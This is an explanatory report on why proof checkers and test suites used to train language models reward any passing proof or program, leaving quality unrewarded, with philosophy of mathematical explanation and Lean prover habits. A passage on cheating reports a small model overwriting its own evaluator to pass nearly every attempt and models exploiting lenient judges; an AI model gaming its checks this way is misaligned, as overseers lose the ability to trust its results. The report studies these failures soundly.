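# Proofs and Code That Pass Their Checks but Are Poor: What Verifiers Miss and Whether Quality Can Be Rewarded

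## What does a proof checker or a test suite leave out?

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work. In mathematics the verifier is a proof checker, which decides whether a proof in a formal language establishes its theorem. In software it is usually a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. AI developers use both to train language models. The model writes many attempts, the verifier passes or fails each one, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like those that passed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes this as a principal recipe for improving how language models reason.

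A valid proof can teach a mathematician nothing, and a program that passes every test can still be so tangled that nobody dares to change it. Both get the same verdict as good work, so a model that learns only from verdicts gets no signal to prefer the better work.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, usually as a series of tactics, which are commands that each carry out one or more steps of reasoning, such as unfolding a definition or simplifying an expression. Lean's textbook describes tactics as instructions for building a proof term, the fully expanded object that spells out every step. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks that term. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". The soundness of the result therefore doesn't depend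 on whether a tactic is buggy or was written by a language model, because the kernel rejects any term with a gap.

The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the kernel's parts: names, expressions, declarations, a record of what the user has already declared, and the machinery for manipulating these. None of these parts measures a proof's clarity or insight.

There are at least two ways to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n below 100. One is to check all hundred values with `decide`, a tactic that runs a decision procedure (an algorithm that settles every statement of a certain kind). Another is to note that one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is even too. The kernel accepts both proofs, but only the second still works if someone removes the condition "below 100" from the theorem.

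Mathematicians have good reason to trust the checker's verdict on correctness. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The article was prompted by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found with the company's model Claude and announced in November 2026. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result, although the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean that no human can digest.

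### How a test suite accepts a program

A unit test pairs an input with the output that a small piece of a program should give. A program passes the suite if every output matches. A suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to write down, whereas the kernel covers every case of a theorem. The consequence for training, according to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is that failing a test is good evidence that a program is wrong, but passing every test is necessary and not sufficient for correctness.

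Like the kernel, the suite has no access to how the program reaches its results, only to the outputs. Two programs that return the same values on the tested inputs therefore get the same test results, even if one has ten lines and the other has a thousand.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models. The model receives a fixed positive reward if its answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese model that made the approach popular, applied the method to mathematics problems with definite answers and to programs run against predefined test cases.

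Let V(y) = 1 if the verifier accepts an output y and V(y) = 0 if it rejects it, and let Y₁ be the set of accepted outputs. All outputs in Y₁ have the same value of V, so V cannot rank one above another. A model's expected reward is the probability that its output is in Y₁. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the resulting objective as completely flat over all models whose outputs always pass. A model that only writes the hundred-case proof scores 1, as does a model that only writes the proof about neighbouring numbers, or any mixture of the two.

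In practice training works on groups of samples. The model makes, say, eight attempts at the same theorem, and each attempt's reward minus the group average sets how hard training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. (This is the simplified version that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed.) Suppose four of the eight pass:

- The average is 4/8 = 0.5.
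- Each passing proof gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, the clear one and the ugly one alike.
- Each failing proof gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every push is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much the proofs differ in quality. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. This makes sense if the aim is to pass more often, but the discarded groups in which every answer passed are also the most convenient place to compare accepted answers to the same problem, and their share grows as the model improves.

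The original form of the calculation, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the group's standard deviation. With four passes in eight, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the pushes double to +1 and −1 and the two good proofs still tie. A difference in length does break the tie, because GRPO averages over the length of each response. Liu and colleagues point out that shorter correct responses therefore get larger updates, and they treat this as a bias to remove. It is an unintended result of the averaging, and the length counted is that of the model's whole response, including any reasoning before the final answer.

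Training pushes the model equally toward each passing sample, so the most common style among them gets the largest total push. If three of the four passing proofs are brute-force case checks and one is clear, the brute-force style gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the clear style gets 0.5. In the next round the model writes even more case checks, and those collect even more of the reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* and looked for it using tasks that each have many correct solutions. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three methods in five task domains, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22. The Python solutions counted as different if they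 returned different sets of values, not if their code differed in style, so the experiment is evidence that training narrows the range of accepted answers, but not that it favors the ugly ones. Which answers it favors depends largely on what the model already tended to write.

Many training recipes add a penalty for straying from the starting model. This penalty can preserve the starting model's preferences among outputs that pass the checker, but it can't improve them. Dymetman derives that in the ideal case, as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, training removes all rejected outputs and leaves the relative odds of the accepted ones unchanged. If the starting model wrote three brute-force proofs for every clear one, the trained model does too. Real models can't match this ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that they tend to collapse onto a handful of accepted outputs instead.

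### Wrong, cheating or poor

People who complain that AI output "passes but is bad" can mean different things. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list.

Code may be wrong and still pass because the tests cover too few cases. For example, a classic mistake in a function that finds the largest number in a list is to start the running maximum at zero. The function passes if every test list contains a positive number, but given the list −3, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1.

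Test suites pass incorrect code often enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9% when HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, had 80 times as many tests. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still passed for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs from open-source projects. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and a pipeline of AI agents did so in 4.1%.

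The output may also cheat the checker. A function that is supposed to find a maximum might instead overwrite the file that does the comparing, so that every comparison reports a match. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own evaluator. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In Lean, code inside a proof file can try to get an unchecked theorem past the kernel. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. When the stakes are high, it recommends a tool that rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a trusted copy.

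Finally, the output may be correct but poor. This version of the function returns the right answer for every list, but it has a separate branch for each list length from one to ten, then a general loop, and all eleven repeat the same comparison. Anyone who wants the smallest number instead has to make the same edit eleven times and may miss one. More tests will not catch this problem, because the function does not fail on any input. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) list such programs, which behave correctly but are hard to understand, among the reasons why a single score suits software badly.

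A library can likewise reject a valid Lean proof. The contribution guide of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, asks for generality, integration with the rest of the library and maintainability, and it warns that AI-written code still fell far short of these standards in March 2026. This is the reviewers' considered opinion, not a measurement, and models have improved since. The warning concerns code that Lean accepts, since a proof that does not compile would be rejected before reviewers considered these standards.

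The rest of this report is about work that is correct but poor. Cheating is a separate problem with separate remedies. Thin tests are harder to separate from poor quality, because some habits that make code poor also hide mistakes. For example, a function that catches an error and returns a made-up default value passes any test suite that never triggers the error. Whether the function is wrong or merely bad depends on whether anybody specified what should happen in that case. Stricter tests do not always settle whether code is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a check of programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, another set of exercises, but failed an extended version. Only about half of those programs were really wrong.

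The line between correctness and quality is clearer for proofs than for code. The kernel checks every case of the theorem, so a wrong result gets through mainly when the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. A better proof would not fix that mismatch.

### Why pass or fail is still the preferred reward

Developers still train on pass/fail verdicts despite these limits, partly because training needs enormous numbers of verdicts and, once the tests or the formal statement exist, no human has to grade. The verdicts are also repeatable. Masud and colleagues note that rewards from compilers and tests are deterministic and do not depend on any model, whereas a learned grader can drift as models change. Other people can also check the verdicts, since a failed test comes with the input that broke the program and anyone can rerun a proof checker's kernel on their own machine.

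In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), DeepSeek judged raw test results too noisy, because some problems had too few tests, and trained a reward model on them instead. The reward model did better on the company's in-house programming problems. By the end of that year, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks altogether, because the company had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Gupta and Joshi describe similar exploits, including language-model judges that approve an answer consisting of a single colon, and a training run against such a judge in which 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

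Pass or fail is also an imperfect signal. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests require implementation details that the task never mentioned and so reject working code. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that running programs takes time, and that the reward carries almost no information on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails.

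Training can tolerate a lot of error in the reward if the error is random. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model was less robust and collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can do far more damage. When researchers rigged the checker in a set of arithmetic tasks to accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A reward for quality can therefore be noisy, as long as the model can't find a shortcut that reliably raises the score.

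## What makes one correct proof better than another?

A verifier gives the same result for every valid proof of a theorem, so anyone who wants to reward better proofs needs another criterion. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed several, and it helps to try them on a simple theorem: n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n.

### Two proofs that 6 divides n³ − n

One proof checks remainders. If n leaves remainder r when divided by 6, then n³ − n leaves the same remainder as r³ − r, so only six values need checking.

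| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r³ − r | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 120 |

All six are multiples of 6, so the theorem is true. Lean's `decide` tactic can do these checks.

Another proof factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 2 × 3 = 6.

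The factoring proof suggests a more general theorem. If the product of three consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 1 × 2 × 3, perhaps the product of four is always a multiple of 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and the product of k of them a multiple of k!, the product of the numbers from 1 to k. This is true, and ProofWiki's *Product of 3 Consecutive Integers is Divisible by 6* derives the three-number theorem from it. Someone who has only seen the table has no obvious reason to guess it. A table could confirm the guess for only one k at a time, and it would need 24 rows for k = 4 and 3,628,800 for k = 10.

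The factoring proof doesn't quite prove the general fact either. Among four consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 2, one of 3 and one of 4, but the multiples of 2 and 4 might be the same number. The proof also needs the observation that two of the four are even and one of those is a multiple of 4. A counting argument covers every k at once. If m is the largest of k consecutive positive numbers, their product divided by k! is the number of ways to choose k objects from m, which must be a whole number. For k = 3, (n³ − n)/6 is the number of ways to choose three objects from n + 1.

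### Understanding and explanation

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston, a leading geometer, argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and he measures success by whether people can think more clearly and effectively about the subject. He observes that beginners with a computer may print the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't want the list. By this standard, the factoring proof is better if it leaves people understanding more, as it probably does for most readers. But Thurston gives no test to apply to the text of a proof. He thinks one has to ask "who understands what, and when".

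Thurston also had a stake in the matter. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, and that he never fully published the proof in question. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Proof checkers now address much of their concern, but Thurston's concern remains.

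The philosopher Mark Steiner held that what makes a proof explanatory is found in the proof itself. In his 1978 definition, which Gijsbers quotes, an explanatory proof refers to a "characterizing property" of something in the theorem. Readers must be able to see that the result depends on this property and how the theorem would change for a different object. Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, gives the example of a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. The altitude to the longest side cuts a right triangle into two smaller triangles similar to the whole, and the theorem follows because their areas add up to the area of the whole. If the angle is not a right angle, a piece of area is left over, and calculating it gives the law of cosines, which extends the theorem to all triangles.

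Steiner's test favours the factoring proof over the table, because changing three consecutive numbers to four changes the divisor from 6 to 24. But it also favours a proof by induction, though Steiner thought such proofs usually fail to explain. Moving from one run of three numbers to the next changes the product by 3n(n + 1). This is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is even, so if the theorem holds for one run, it holds for the next. For runs of k numbers, the change is k times the product of the k − 1 numbers that the two runs share. If that product is always a multiple of (k − 1)!, the change is a multiple of k!. The induction proof therefore extends to every k, and does so more smoothly than the factoring proof.

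Lange (2016) uses the step from three numbers to four against Steiner in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, and offers a different criterion. People ask why a theorem holds when a feature of it strikes them, such as symmetry, simplicity or the lack of exceptions. A proof explains the theorem if it derives that feature from a similar one in the set-up. Here the striking feature is that every run of three numbers gives a multiple of 6. The factoring proof covers all runs in the same way. The induction proof falls short "by a whisker" in Lange's view, because it handles the first run separately.

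Lange's clearest example uses a calculator keypad. Take the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal, in either direction, then repeat them backwards, as in 123321. All sixteen resulting numbers are multiples of 37. Checking each number separately proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. The explanation is that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is therefore 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37.

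Philosophers disagree about whether proofs by induction explain their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, Lange argued that if an induction starting from 1 explains a result, so does one that starts from 5 and works both up and down. The case of 1 would then help explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular. Several philosophers have rejected this argument. The factoring proof also involves some cases, since the usual way to show that one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 is to check the three possible remainders. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, accepts that the difference is one of degree: a proof with two cases can still explain, one with twelve explains less, and there is no clear threshold.

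Dowek's definition is probably the easiest to turn into a computer program. Under it, a proof explains a statement if it first proves something more general, without enumerating cases, and then specialises. Long multiplication proves that 12345679 × 36 = 444444444, but it is more illuminating to show that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111, which one can then multiply by any digit. The counting proof about n³ − n fits this pattern because it deals with all k and then sets k = 3. However, it is easy to generalise a statement without explaining it. Lange constructs a theorem that covers two particular equations and every equilateral triangle, which makes it more general than a statement about either equation, but it doesn't explain either of them.

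### Simplicity and beauty

In 1900 David Hilbert presented a famous list of open problems, and the published version had 23. In *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, Thiele (2003) found another in Hilbert's notebooks. Hilbert had meant to ask for criteria for judging the simplicity of proofs, and for proofs that certain proofs are the simplest possible. He wrote that under given conditions there can be only one simplest proof, and he thought that in elementary geometry it could be found by counting steps.

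For n³ − n, the number of steps in a proof depends on which results can be assumed without proof. If a library already contains the theorem about k consecutive numbers, the simplest proof is to set k = 3. For a reader who knows only how to work with remainders, the simplest proof may be the table of remainders. Hilbert's phrase about given conditions allows for this difference, but someone has to choose the conditions.

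When a theorem has two proofs, Hilbert also wanted mathematicians to derive each from the other or find out which different assumptions the proofs use. This is easier to do here, because we can factor r³ − r in each column of the table, and the argument about consecutive numbers then shows why every entry is a multiple of 6.

Thiele notes that mathematicians often use simplicity as a guide to beauty, and that both are highly subjective. Lange suspects that explanatory proofs are all beautiful, or at least not ugly, but that a beautiful proof need not explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* reports Catarina Dutilh Novaes's stronger claim that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful are mostly responding to how well it explains. If she is right, a separate score for beauty would mostly count explanation twice. Marcus Giaquinto doubts that beauty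 and explanation are so closely linked. In the example, judgments of the two agree, since the table is an enumeration by cases, which the mathematician G. H. Hardy called "one of the duller forms of mathematical argument".

### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 and used a computer to check that each has a property called reducibility. (Roughly, no smallest counterexample can contain a reducible map.)

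Dowek thinks that this enumeration does not explain the theorem and needs an explanation of its own. He compares it to drawing 1,482 triangles and finding that in each one the perpendicular bisectors of the sides meet at a point. Anyone who did this would want to know why. Thurston believed that the controversy over the proof came from a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

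The proof did settle the question, and the reduction to a finite list is itself a substantial idea. Timothy Chow defends computer-assisted proofs more generally in *Discussion*, a thread that Buzzard opened in 2025 on the Lean community's chat forum. Chow says the origin of an argument shouldn't matter if people have vetted it properly. He had served on a committee that awarded a mathematics prize to the proof of a counting conjecture, even though the proof depended on a computer file that was awkward to obtain and run.

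I think vetting is a good answer to doubts about correctness, but it doesn't touch Thurston's complaint.

Formally checking a proof can remove doubt about its correctness, but it doesn't shorten a long computation within the proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is an example. According to The Indian Express, referees spent years on the proof and could not certify all of it. Formalising it for a computer to check then removed the doubt, but took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

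Some theorems may have no explanation. Mathematicians regard the repeated 1828 in the decimal expansion of e (2.718281828...) as a coincidence, for example. As of 2023, Dowek knew of no proof of the four colour theorem that avoids enumerating cases. It would be unfair to mark down the 1976 proof for doing so when there may be no alternative.

### Qualities that can conflict

People who call a proof "good" may have any of several qualities in mind. The two proofs about n³ − n compare as follows:

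| Quality | What it means | Remainder table | Factoring proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The proof shows why the result holds | Hardly | Yes, if the question is why there are no exceptions |
| Readability | The intended reader can follow each step | Easy for anyone who knows remainders | Easy for anyone who knows basic algebra |
| Lemma decomposition | Useful intermediate facts stand on their own | The reduction to remainders is reusable, the six entries are not | Facts about consecutive numbers are reusable |
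| Generality | The same argument proves other things | Works for any polynomial and divisor, one table at a time | Extends to longer runs, with changes |
| Economy | The proof uses few steps and little prior knowledge | Six small sums | One factorisation and two facts |
| Speed of checking | The checker has little work to do | Fast here, slow for large divisors | Fast |

A shorter proof can explain less than a longer one, as with a theorem of Euler's. The number of ways to write n as a sum of odd numbers equals the number of ways to write it as a sum of different numbers. For n = 5 there are three of each: 5, 3 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, against 5, 4 + 1 and 3 + 2. Euler encoded the two counts as infinite products and turned one into the other with a few lines of algebra. James Joseph Sylvester instead drew each sum of odd numbers as centred rows of dots, then regrouped the dots along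 bent lines to get a sum of different numbers, which pairs the two kinds of sum one to one. Lange quotes combinatorialists who find that such pairings give the deepest understanding of why the counts agree. He adds that proofs like Euler's may be much shorter, or may help people find new theorems.

An explanatory proof can also be hard to read. The philosopher Christopher Pincock singles out the proof from Galois theory as the one that explains why no general formula using radicals solves fifth-degree equations, but a reader has to learn a good deal of abstract algebra to understand it.

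Proofs that use powerful general methods can fail to explain their results too. Real closed fields are number systems that share the basic algebra of the real numbers. A transfer principle lets mathematicians prove a statement for the real numbers and carry it over to every other real closed field. Gregory Brumfiel refused to use this principle in his book on these fields because he thought such proofs explain the result only for the real numbers. He also noted that a decision procedure could in principle supply elementary proofs, but that working out such a proof might be physically impossible.

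A short proof may be slow to check, since `decide` is one word whether the table has six entries or three million. Dowek gives the example of proving that no whole number has the square 1800. A person can prove this by noting that 42² = 1764 and 43² = 1849, and that squares only get larger. A decision procedure tries every number from 0 to 42. The procedure works for every equation in one unknown, but Dowek says the proofs it produces are never explanatory.

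How well a proof is broken into parts depends partly on the library around it. In Buzzard's thread, Joseph Myers warned that an AI might write a thousand proofs on top of awkward definitions and tidy each into high-quality Lean without pointing out that the definitions should change. In *Motivated proofs*, Morris (2020) reports having argued earlier that explanatory proofs do not generally help mathematicians reuse their resources.

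### When brute force is enough

For many true statements, there is no reason to ask why they are true. Dowek gives the product of two arbitrary numbers, 7678 × 3706 = 28454668, and asks what there could be to explain. Lange makes the same point about the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3, which equals 4. Long proofs contain many intermediate steps like these. If an author uses the fact that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 only once, in an argument about something else, the six-entry table is fine, and a digression on consecutive numbers would distract from the main argument.

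Brute force also requires no clever idea, and it can disprove a claim as well as prove one. For example, checking n = 2 shows that 4 does not always divide n³ − n, because the value there is 6. A reward that penalised every case check would discourage sensible uses of brute force as well as lazy ones.

### Explanatory to whom?

Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubt that any proof is explanatory in itself. As Lange describes their view, calling a proof explanatory means only that it is the kind of proof a given audience wants. Lange replies that someone might want to see all sixteen keypad numbers checked, but the checks still won't show them why 37 divides every one. He also thinks explanation depends on context, though, because different features of a theorem can stand out to different people.

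Sources differ on how much people disagree about which proofs are better. Lange finds that working mathematicians' judgments about his examples are widely shared, and that non-mathematicians easily appreciate them. Morris finds that mathematicians and philosophers have "vastly different intuitions" about which proofs explain. *Bridging knowing and proving in mathematics* (Balacheff, 2014) reports that mathematicians, teachers and learners respond very differently to the same set of proofs. These findings could all be right, because Lange chose clear cases and mostly compared a good proof with a bad one.

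Even the remainder table may give some readers insight. Dividing its entries by 6 gives 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 and 20. A reader who knows Pascal's triangle, the standard table of the numbers of ways to choose objects, may recognise a diagonal of the triangle and arrive at the counting proof.

If how well a proof explains a theorem depends on the reader, a score for explanation needs at least three inputs: the proof, the theorem and the intended reader. Suppose specialists rate the counting proof 9 out of 10 and the table 3, while beginners rate them 2 and 6. On a panel split equally between the two groups, the counting proof averages 5.5 and the table 4.5. If nine in ten of the panel are beginners, the counting proof averages 2.7 and the table 5.7. A model trained on these scores would therefore learn preferences that depend on who was chosen for the panel.

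Proof quality can still be scored. A designer can name the audience, such as mathlib reviewers or second-year students, and measure how often its members agree before training on their ratings. Comparing proofs of the same theorem also helps, because an absolute score would penalise a prover for working on theorems that have no explanatory proof. Checking time and the number of cases can be measured separately without a reader, so human judgment can be kept for explanation and readability.

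## Why do provers trained by reinforcement write brute-force proofs?

A prover is an AI model that writes formal proofs. Accepted proofs from many provers consist of a long series of intermediate claims, each proved by a tactic that searches or computes until it succeeds. The usual explanation is that training rewards any proof that passes, and proofs that use these strong tactics often pass. This explains the clutter well, since the reward doesn't discourage it, but it explains the reliance on strong tactics less well, because models relied on them before any reinforcement learning.

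### What the strong tactics do

Seven of Lean's automation tactics come up again and again:

| Tactic | What it does | What the reader doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| `linarith` | Proves an inequality by adding up multiples of known ones | Which multiples it used |
| `nlinarith` | Multiplies known facts together, adds some squares, then works like `linarith` | Which products mattered |
| `norm_num` | Evaluates expressions with concrete numbers | The arithmetic |
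| `decide` | Runs a decision procedure, often a check of all cases | Why the cases all agree |
| `omega` | Proves linear statements about whole numbers | How the facts combine |
| `aesop` | Searches through a stock of rules, most promising first | Which rules worked |
| `grind` | Collects known equalities, splits into cases and calls several solvers | The cases and facts it needed |

Suppose a proof has established x + y ≤ 3 and x − y ≤ 1, and the goal is x ≤ 2. Adding the two inequalities gives 2x ≤ 4, and halving that gives the result. `linarith` finds this combination, but the proof file contains only `linarith`. A reader can easily reconstruct the argument when there are two facts, but it is much harder with twenty, because the tactic takes all of them as input and the file doesn't show which ones it used.

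The tactic `nlinarith` often needs a hint. To prove 2ab ≤ a² + b², for example, an author can supply the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. That hint is the whole idea of the proof, but it appears in brackets after the tactic with no explanation.

### A proof that passes

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, print a machine proof of a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem is part of miniF2F, a standard benchmark of mostly competition mathematics, under the name imo_1960_p2. It asks which real numbers x satisfy

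4x² / (1 − √(1 + 2x))² < 2x + 9.

The Lean version gives away the answer and asks for a proof that −1/2 ≤ x < 45/8.

A person might write s for √(1 + 2x). Then 2x = s² − 1, so 4x² = (s − 1)²(s + 1)², and the left side simplifies to (s + 1)². The right side is s² + 8. The inequality becomes 2s < 7, so s < 7/2 and x < 45/8.

The machine proof opens with `have h_3 : 0 ≤ (1 + 2 * x) := by linarith`. `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and this one repeats an assumption of the theorem. The main claims are:

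| Claim | How the proof gets it | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ 1 + 2x | `linarith` | Redundant: the theorem assumes it |
| 0 ≤ √(1 + 2x) | A library theorem | Used by no later line by name |
| 0 ≤ (1 + 2x)√(1 + 2x) | `positivity` | Used by no later line by name |
| 0 < (1 − √(1 + 2x))² | A library theorem and `nlinarith` | Needed to multiply out the fraction |
| −1/2 ≤ x | `nlinarith` with two hints | Follows from 0 ≤ 1 + 2x alone, so neither hint is needed |
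| If x ≥ 45/8, the left side is at least 2x + 9 | `nlinarith` with two hints | Contains nearly all the mathematics |
| x < 45/8 | `linarith` | Follows by contradiction |

The decisive line is `nlinarith [sq_sqrt (show 0 ≤ 1 + 2 * x from by linarith), hge]`. Writing s for √(1 + 2x), its hints are that s² = 1 + 2x and that x ≥ 45/8. From these the tactic must show that (2x + 9)(1 − s)² ≤ 4x². The right side minus the left is (s − 1)²(2s − 7), which is nonnegative when s ≥ 7/2, or equivalently when x ≥ 45/8. Neither this factorisation nor the number 7/2 appears in the proof. A reader would have to delete the two unnamed claims and run Lean again to find out whether they helped `nlinarith`.

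### How training reinforces the habit

Training starts from a model that has already learned from existing Lean proofs, so its first attempts use the styles it picked up from them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the typical reward in theorem proving as a binary signal of whether the finished proof succeeds. Lean may warn about an unnecessary step, but *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) notes that such warnings don't affect validation, so the model isn't penalized for useless lines.

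Rewarding any proof that passes the checker can favour strong tactics, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model can prove a theorem in six steps, each citing a library result, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all six steps pass with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Suppose a one-line proof using a single strong tactic works 60% of the time. In 100 attempts of each kind, about 53 library proofs and 60 one-line proofs earn a reward, so training reinforces the strong tactic more often.

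The advantage compounds over rounds. Suppose the model starts by using each style half the time, then retrains on its accepted proofs and copies their mix on new theorems. The odds of it using the strong tactic then grow by a factor of 0.60/0.53 ≈ 1.13 per round. After ten rounds the tactic accounts for about 77% of attempts, and after twenty for about 92%.

But the result depends on how reliable the library steps are. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all six succeed 74% of the time, and the same loop favours the library proof. The two styles break even at about 92% per step. Training on pass or fail therefore favours whichever style the model can currently execute more reliably, whether that is brute force or library steps.

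Real training can also neglect rare proofs that pass. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a prover on about 9,600 theorems with GRPO, sampling 32 attempts at each. They ranked the attempts at the first 800 problems by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. The trained model solved more problems than the original with a few attempts at each, but fewer with hundreds.

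He and colleagues countered this by cutting the reward for a correct proof by up to 25% if the model was already likely to write it. With this change and a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model, the prover solved 8,023 training problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. They measured how likely the proofs were but did not measure their clarity. Still, if clear proofs are rare in the original model's output, ordinary training will tend to leave them rare.

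Many systems also retrain on their own accepted proofs, so useless steps can become training examples. In one example from *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), the prover took 30 steps to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i). Most of the steps rearranged terms, sometimes back and forth. Deleting steps one at a time, and keeping each deletion that left the proof valid, cut it to three steps. In a representative run, this procedure simplified 59% of proofs longer than one step. NanoProof stores only the simplified versions for retraining, so the model doesn't learn from the discarded steps.

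Without such pruning, proofs can grow very long. ByteDance's Seed-Prover produced a 4,357-line Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 IMO. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model trained to shorten such proofs, reports that this one has sixteen times as many characters as its informal counterpart. It attributes the length to a reward that depends only on correctness. Some of the extra length comes from formalisation itself, since Lean needs details that a human author can leave out, and the ratio doesn't show how much.

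### Macbeth's critique

In her April 2025 talk *Proofs and the tools they use*, the mathematician Heather Macbeth compared Lean proofs of competition problems from recent AI papers with her own versions, without naming the AI systems. She found much of the machine-written text irrelevant. She also found that the models didn't make full use of `linarith` and of `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions, and spelled out steps that the tactics could have handled alone.

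Her own versions also use automation, and sometimes brute force. A 1987 problem asks about integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Her proof shows that y² ≤ 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then checks the cases. A 1962 IMO problem has the condition √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. She singles out one intermediate fact, √(x + 1) < 7/4 − 2x, which leads to the answer.

Macbeth's complaint is therefore that the models use automation badly. She favours proofs with few steps, each calling a standard algorithm for a precise purpose. For a 1990 problem with a sum of fractions, her proof clears the denominators and then uses a Gröbner basis calculation, a standard way to show that one polynomial equation follows from others. For a 1983 IMO inequality, she writes down an expression that is clearly not negative, expands it and halves it. She calls this style "hard to write but easy to read"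 for humans.

She pointed out that developers trained these systems only to produce proofs, with no reward for short or good ones. But she suggested that the models rarely wrote in her preferred style because of gaps in their training data. Some of the key tactics dated only from 2022. The tactic for Gröbner bases, `polyrith`, replaces itself with the calculation it finds, so its name may never appear in a finished file. Humans also seldom write this way.

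Macbeth chose her examples to criticise them, so they don't show how common the faults were, and provers have improved a great deal since. Sensible case checks are one reason not to penalise all automation, and the proofs she prefers are another.

### Provers before and after reinforcement learning

If pass-or-fail training causes the habit, a prover should rely more on strong tactics after training than before. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of its prover, Reaper-1, which has 1.7 billion parameters and builds a proof by submitting one command at a time to Lean. One version is from before reinforcement learning, one from after four stages of it and one from after five. The comparison uses 151 miniF2F problems that all three versions could solve.

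| | Before | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average commands per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
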